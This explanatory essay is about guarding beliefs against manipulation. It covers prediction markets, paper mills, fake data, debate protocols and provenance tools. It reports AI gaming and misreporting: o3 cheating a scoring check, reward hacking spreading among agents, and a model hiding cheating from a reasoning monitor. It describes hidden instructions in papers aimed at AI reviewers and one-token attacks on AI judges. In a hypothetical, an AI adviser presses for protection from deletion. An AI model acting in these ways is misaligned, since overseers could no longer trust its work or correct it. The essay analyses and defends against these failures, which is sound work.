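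The source named to settle a market may also be making its own judgement. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a market on activity in the wallets of Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. Its settlement depends on which wallets the analysis company Arkham attributes to the inventor. As of 6 December 2026, traders had challenged two proposals to settle it as "yes".

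Ten disputed markets among many thousands would hardly affect an average of all forecasts, but someone building a false record needs to corrupt only a few well-chosen markets. In the earlier test of 83 questions, a source that was right 80% of the time had about a 5% chance of reaching the pass mark of 73. If it can get five of its wrong answers settled as right, it needs only 68 genuine successes, and its chance of passing rises to about 38%. A source that is right 90% of the time would then be only about twice as likely to pass as the 80% source, instead of nearly 20 times as likely.

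The listener could count only questions that several unrelated sources can settle, such as an election result that rival parties accept. They could also exclude markets with so much money at stake that tampering would be profitable. These precautions make the record harder to manipulate, but they also shrink it and exclude many of the disputed political questions on which the listener most wants advice.

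### Fabricated papers and data

Scientific records face attacks on a larger scale. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake research papers, or places on their author lists, to people who need publications for their careers. In August 2025, Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the number of suspected paper-mill papers had been doubling every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubled about every 15 years. If those rates continued for six years, the suspected share of all papers would grow twelvefold.

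Some journal editors may help to publish the fake papers they should catch. Richardson and colleagues found that 45 editors had handled 1.3% of the papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* but about 30% of those it later retracted. This doesn't prove that any particular editor was dishonest, since some may have been careless or worked in fields that paper mills targeted. But a listener who accepts anything a respectable journal publishes is relying on a check that fails much more often with some editors than with others.

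Access to raw data makes fabrication easier to detect. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. When he could see the data for individual patients, he judged that 44% of trials contained false data, such as blocks of figures copied from one patient to another. When he could see only the manuscript, the figure was 2%. The two groups weren't directly comparable, because he at first asked for patient data mainly when he was already suspicious, and later for all trials from certain countries. Even so, many trials in the second group probably contained fabricated data that the manuscript didn't reveal.

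Raw data can be fake too. In 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green which seemed to show that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change voters' views on same-sex marriage for months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the work and set out to extend it. Their attempt to collect new data led to the discovery that the survey company LaCour claimed to have used had no record of the project, and that his data closely resembled an older survey with random noise added. Green, who had trusted LaCour's data, asked *Science* to retract the paper. Anyone could have rerun LaCour's analysis on his data file and obtained the published results, so a check that required only reproduction would have accepted the claim.

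Persuaders could respond by supplying the new data as well. In the earlier example where wrong ideas had a 20% chance of a significant result, 93% of the findings that replicated were true. If fraudsters also publish fake successful replications for 10% of the false findings, only 74% of the findings that appear to replicate would be true. The likelihood ratio of a successful replication would fall from 32 to about 6.5.

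A listener can guard against this by choosing the replication team, or drawing one by lot from teams with no connection to the original authors. Having somebody watch the data being collected also helps. A persuader with a large budget could still set up laboratories years in advance, but that would cost far more than writing a fake paper.

### Judges that an AI can learn to satisfy

AI systems now produce more work than people can read, so developers often use automatic tests or other AI models to check it. A system can learn to satisfy these verifiers without doing the task. In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, o3 was asked to write a faster program, but it found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that.

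Training on a judge's verdicts can make this worse, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a system succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts at a task. If the judge accepts every success and 5% of the failures, it approves 49 failures, so 71% of the attempts that training rewards are failures. On an easier task with 800 successes, the same judge approves only 10 failures, about 1% of the rewarded attempts. Training with a judge that works well on tasks people can already solve may therefore teach a system to cheat on tasks they can't.

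Obviously empty answers can also fool AI judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, from July 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues got several models to mark answers correct that consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The same month, the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers containing instructions to AI reviewers, hidden from human readers by methods such as white text on a white background. Some of the instructions were to give only positive comments, and an AI reviewer might follow them.

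Cheating can spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, from November 2026, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing the check accept a teammate's cheating. Showing them that the check had rejected it did little to stop them from cheating, and they also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

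These results suggest that a large number of AI checkers may not provide independent opinions. If checkers can see one another's work, one that discovers how to get approval dishonestly may teach the rest. The experiments concern agents doing tasks, so they don't directly measure how often a group of checkers would approve the same false claim. But they give a good reason to keep checkers apart until each has reached a verdict.

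Monitoring a system's reasoning helps only as long as the system doesn't learn to hide it. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers used one model to check the reasoning another model wrote as it worked for signs of cheating. The monitor caught a lot of cheating. When the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid being flagged, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers can keep a check informative by never using it in training, though they will be tempted to retrain a system that fails until it passes.

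### Repairs, and beliefs that outlast them

Published attacks tend to make defenders look faster than they are. Kumar announced his disproof publicly, and any mathematician would have been suspicious of such a famous result. Isolating the bug took three days. But Brossard lists as vulnerable every version up to that summer of Lean 4, whose first official release was in 2023. An attacker who had found the bug earlier and used it to prove an obscure lemma in a security product might have gone unnoticed for years.

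In the long run, defenders of proof checkers still seem to have the advantage. AI finds bugs for developers as well as attackers, a repaired bug normally stays repaired, and a verified checker removes a whole class of bugs. Defenders can also run old proofs through a repaired checker, as Brossard advises organisations that depend on Lean to do. This can be quick, since Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Formal checking also still catches ordinary mistakes. Xena reports that a sign error has led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, none of which came with Lean code.

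Attackers have more of an advantage outside mathematics. No software update can settle the meaning of the word "permanent" or secure every airport thermometer, and closing one paper mill doesn't make the next one harder to open. As AI makes fake data easier to produce, the people who check it will fall further behind unless checking becomes easier too.

Fully repairing a broken check doesn't correct the false beliefs it has already let through. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire, including one that a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders. They later read that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when explaining the fire.

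Scientists have a similar problem with retracted papers. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other passages may have cited parts of the papers that were still sound, but many authors probably didn't know about the retraction. A retracted paper's claims can also spread to articles, textbooks and medical guidelines that no retraction notice mentions.

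The strict rule could make such errors harder to correct, because a notice that a check has failed is itself a new claim. A listener who demands a certificate before changing any belief might keep a belief after its only support had gone. Under a better rule, the listener would record which certificate and which version of the checker each belief depends on. When someone finds a flaw, the listener would return the affected beliefs to their earlier probabilities until they pass a new check. For example, a claim that rose from 10% to 97% because of one proof would go back to 10% while the repaired checker runs.

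A persuader could exploit this rule by inventing flaws to make the listener drop true beliefs. In mathematics the listener can easily test such an accusation. Gopinathan's short proof of a contradiction let anyone confirm that Lean's kernel was faulty, and rerunning a doubtful proof usually takes little effort. The politician's AI might claim that the analyst who cleared the adviser had taken a bribe, which is harder to test. If the politician then suspends every finding the analyst ever made, the AI has defeated the check without having to fool the analyst.

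## Less strict rules and what they give up

Less strict rules would let a patient with suspected meningitis make some use of the doctor's word before a laboratory confirms it, while still limiting what a persuader can do. Such rules might limit how much a claim changes the listener's beliefs or what the listener does in response, or require the listener to hear an opposing view or learn more about the source.

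### Discounting what people say

A listener who discounts claims shifts their belief more when a claim is easier to check and when the speaker gains less from it. Suppose an honest speaker always makes a claim if it is true, and makes it by mistake 5% of the time if it is false. A deceiver also always makes the claim if it is true, but makes it when it is false unless they fear being caught. The table shows how likely a listener should think the claim is after hearing it, if they first thought it 10% likely to be true.

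| Chance that the speaker is a deceiver | Nobody can check the claim | Fear of a check stops nine lies in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 69% |
| 10% | 43% | 67% |
| 50% | 17% | 60% |
| 90% | 11% | 54% |

In the right-hand column, the listener learns a lot from a probable deceiver's claim before anyone checks it, because most deceivers would not have risked the lie. The strict rule ignores this information. It also treats a doctor with nothing to gain the same way as a fraudster.

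However, small discounted steps can add up. An uncheckable message in the bottom row has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. A listener who treated 50 such messages as independent would multiply the odds by nearly 150 and go from 10% to 94%. But a deceiver would have sent all 50 anyway, so together they should multiply the odds by at most 1/0.9, also about 1.1. The listener should therefore treat everything from one source as a single message. A persuader can get round this by writing under 50 names, as the politician's AI did with some of its letters from constituents.

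People also have to notice that they are being manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a detective story argued by two AI advocates, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one advocate used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

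Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests that people are less persuaded by a trick when they notice it. But Liu and colleagues asked about tricks only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

### Restricting action instead of belief

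In 1992 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim, which is a disposition to feel that it is true, from accepting it, which is a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose what they accept but mostly can't choose what they believe. In an example Michael Bratman gave the same year, someone is equally confident that a chair and a tall ladder are sound, but sits on the chair without a thought and inspects the ladder before climbing it. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol for human verifiers, by contrast, accepting a claim means judging it true.

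A rule based on this distinction lets people believe whatever they find convincing, but requires a check before any step they can't undo. The politician could conclude that the adviser is disloyal and stop sharing sensitive files for a month, but could not dismiss the adviser without outside evidence. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people often adopted answers from an assistant they had rated as unreliable, but this rule doesn't depend on resisting persuasion. The politician needs self-control only when about to sign the dismissal letter.

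A politician the AI has convinced may still look for a lenient checker, or decide that the case is too urgent to check. It is safer to give the final decision to somebody the AI has never spoken to. Similarly, a laboratory could let only a few designated staff talk to a new AI system and give them no access to its servers. This fails if the AI's arguments work as well when the staff repeat them to their colleagues.

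Steps that can each be reversed can also add up to something permanent. If the politician stops sharing files, then cancels the weekly meeting, then gives the adviser's staff to someone else, the adviser will probably resign. Waiting can do permanent harm too, as with untreated meningitis. A workable rule has to account for the permanent effects of both acting and waiting.

### Hearing the best case on the other side

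Courts let juries listen to persuasive lawyers because each side has one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things, and each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

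Counting prime numbers shows why this might hold. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. Bob knows the second figure should be 10, so he asks her to split that range again. After at most seven splits, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules against her. For a count up to a trillion, 40 splits would be enough.

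Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer could answer with limited memory, however long the computer would take. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation and the other points to one faulty step. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 binary digits: 20 that identify the step, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs.

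This works only if the opponent can find the faulty step. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy in which the opponent gives a probability for each subclaim. The first debater then has to pick one and show that its probability is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a mistake, the opponent wins.

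Some correct arguments lose under these rules. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims, all of them true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, it is 37% likely. Few people can tell 99% from 99.9%, so the judge has to reject the argument even if it is sound. The protocol guarantees a win for true claims only when the prover can find an argument whose conclusion stays about as likely when these probabilities change slightly.

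A correct verdict also doesn't prevent manipulation on other subjects. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose the one that best serves another aim. In their model, a debater slants each report too slightly to lose, but together the slants can convey more information about an unrelated question with every round. The politician's AI could win an honest debate about flood defences by choosing examples that all involve the adviser's mistakes.

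### Experiments with human and AI judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics, with several AI models and, across five experiments, 507 people as judges. Both teams compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

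| Experiment | Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
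| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people in both studies, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by tossing a coin. The debate group in that study also started below 50%, so guessing would have improved its score. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

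These results are good evidence that an opponent helps when an adviser is as likely to lie as not. They don't show that debate beats an adviser who usually tells the truth. One of the two debaters was always right, so the experiments can't show what happens when both are wrong or secretly cooperate. Two copies of the same model may be poor opponents, as they may be when forecasters are tested against one another.

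The order of speeches can matter more than their style. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study identified the culprit 63% of the time when the advocate accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that advocate spoke second. A panel can balance this by having half its members hear the speeches in the opposite order, but a politician judging alone can't.

The results for AI judges are mixed, and the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, where the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested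 the criticisms instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a listener could check that both conditions hold before relying on a debate.

Debate may also help when an AI is learning to satisfy its judge. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Google DeepMind model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, so its scores rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from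 fully explaining complicated mistakes.

### Shared tools that show where claims come from

Most people will never organise a debate before believing something. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes tools that would do some of the checking for them. With provenance tracing, a reader who taps a claim sees the citations behind it, the original data and a reliability score for each source. Another tool collects a public figure's past statements and scores their predictions and promises. A third attaches corrections to misleading posts if readers from across the political spectrum find them helpful.

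One check can then serve thousands of readers. Forethought estimates that an AI-written note on a social media post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, while scanning everything one person reads for misleading rhetoric would cost at least $1 an hour and possibly hundreds of dollars. The tools could also discourage lying, which would protect people who never use them. In the politician's case, a provenance tool might have shown that the think-tank report had no data behind it and that many of the letters came from one computer.

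Similar information already helps AI agents. *Attacks by Content* gave 19 models 60 misleading documents and measured how often the models passed the false content on to users.

| Protection | Share of attacks passed on, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 62% to 98% |
| Fact-check | 3% to 77% |
| Warning about the source | 0% to 50% |
| Both | 0% to 32% |

The warning worked better than the fact-check for every model. Since all 60 documents were attacks, the experiment doesn't show how often agents would reject a true document because of a mistaken warning. A persuader might very effectively discredit honest sources by attaching false warnings to them.

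Agreement between AI checkers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that when one model judged the same answers several times, the correlation between its errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for a stronger family. At a correlation of 0.7, nine verdicts provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent either.

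People will try to manipulate the scores too. Public figures could delete failed predictions or make only safe ones, so Forethought suggests also tracking who deletes statements and who says anything interesting. It expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps build rival tools. Publishing the scoring method would help honest users audit it but also help persuaders practise against it.

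### One case under five rules

Suppose a government's adviser is a new kind of mind, a computer program that its owner can copy, pause and delete. The adviser says that programs like it suffer, and asks the government to ban deleting them and then to give them property rights and votes. The government initially thinks there is a 5% chance that they can suffer. If the adviser is right, the government may be allowing cruelty on a huge scale. If the adviser is wrong, the government could give votes to programs that feel nothing and that anyone can copy by the million.

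| Rule | What it lets in | What it keeps out | Whom or what the government relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Repeatable experiments on how the minds behave | The argument that they suffer and that their suffering matters | Laboratories that repeat the experiments |
| Discounting | Claims from people with little to gain, and a little of what the adviser says | Most of the minds' own testimony | Its own estimate of each speaker's motives |
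| Restricting action | Any belief, and protections it can later withdraw | Votes, property rights and permanent deletion | Whoever has to approve irreversible steps |
| Opposed advisers | Arguments that survive a capable opponent | Claims the opponent refutes, and true ones the adviser defends badly | An independent opponent and its own judgement |
| Shared tools | Claims with traceable sources and good records | Claims with hidden or circular sources, and perhaps new moral ideas | The people who design and run the tools |

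Under the strict rule, an experiment might establish that the programs give up rewards to avoid certain states. But a program that had learned from human writing might do this without feeling anything, so the result would be weak evidence of suffering. The government could not determine how much such suffering matters even from strong evidence.

Discounting a claim because the speaker may have a motive to deceive would change little here. Suppose honest people would make this claim half the time even if it were false, since they often make mistakes about consciousness. If the adviser is 50% likely to be a deceiver, the government should raise its credence from 5% to about 7%. If the speaker were honest and had no motive to deceive, it should still rise only to about 10%. The rule also works against victims, since those who are suffering nearly always gain from being believed. Defenders of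 slavery could have dismissed Olaudah Equiano's account of it because he stood to gain from being believed.

An opponent could help with the facts, for instance by showing that the adviser had copied its description of pain from a novel. But unlike the debate about primes, which ends with a number the judge can test, this one may end with the question of whether a program's suffering counts. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could trust debate to settle whether a picture shows a cat or a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether people can be argued out of moral feelings that were wrong from the start.

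Shared tools could reveal that several apparently independent reports came from one company that would profit from a new law. They would be less useful for judging an unfamiliar moral idea. A note saying that slavery was wrong would probably not have won broad agreement among British readers in 1787.

Restricting action suits this case best, because deleting a mind and giving it a vote are both hard to undo. The government could order owners to store programs instead of deleting them, and refuse votes until it knows more. It could review the order every two years, with an independent opponent arguing against the adviser. But owners would still be free to run the programs, and if the adviser is right, nobody could undo what those programs suffered in the meantime. Pausing them all would prevent that, but it would cost the owners a lot and might go against the minds' wishes.
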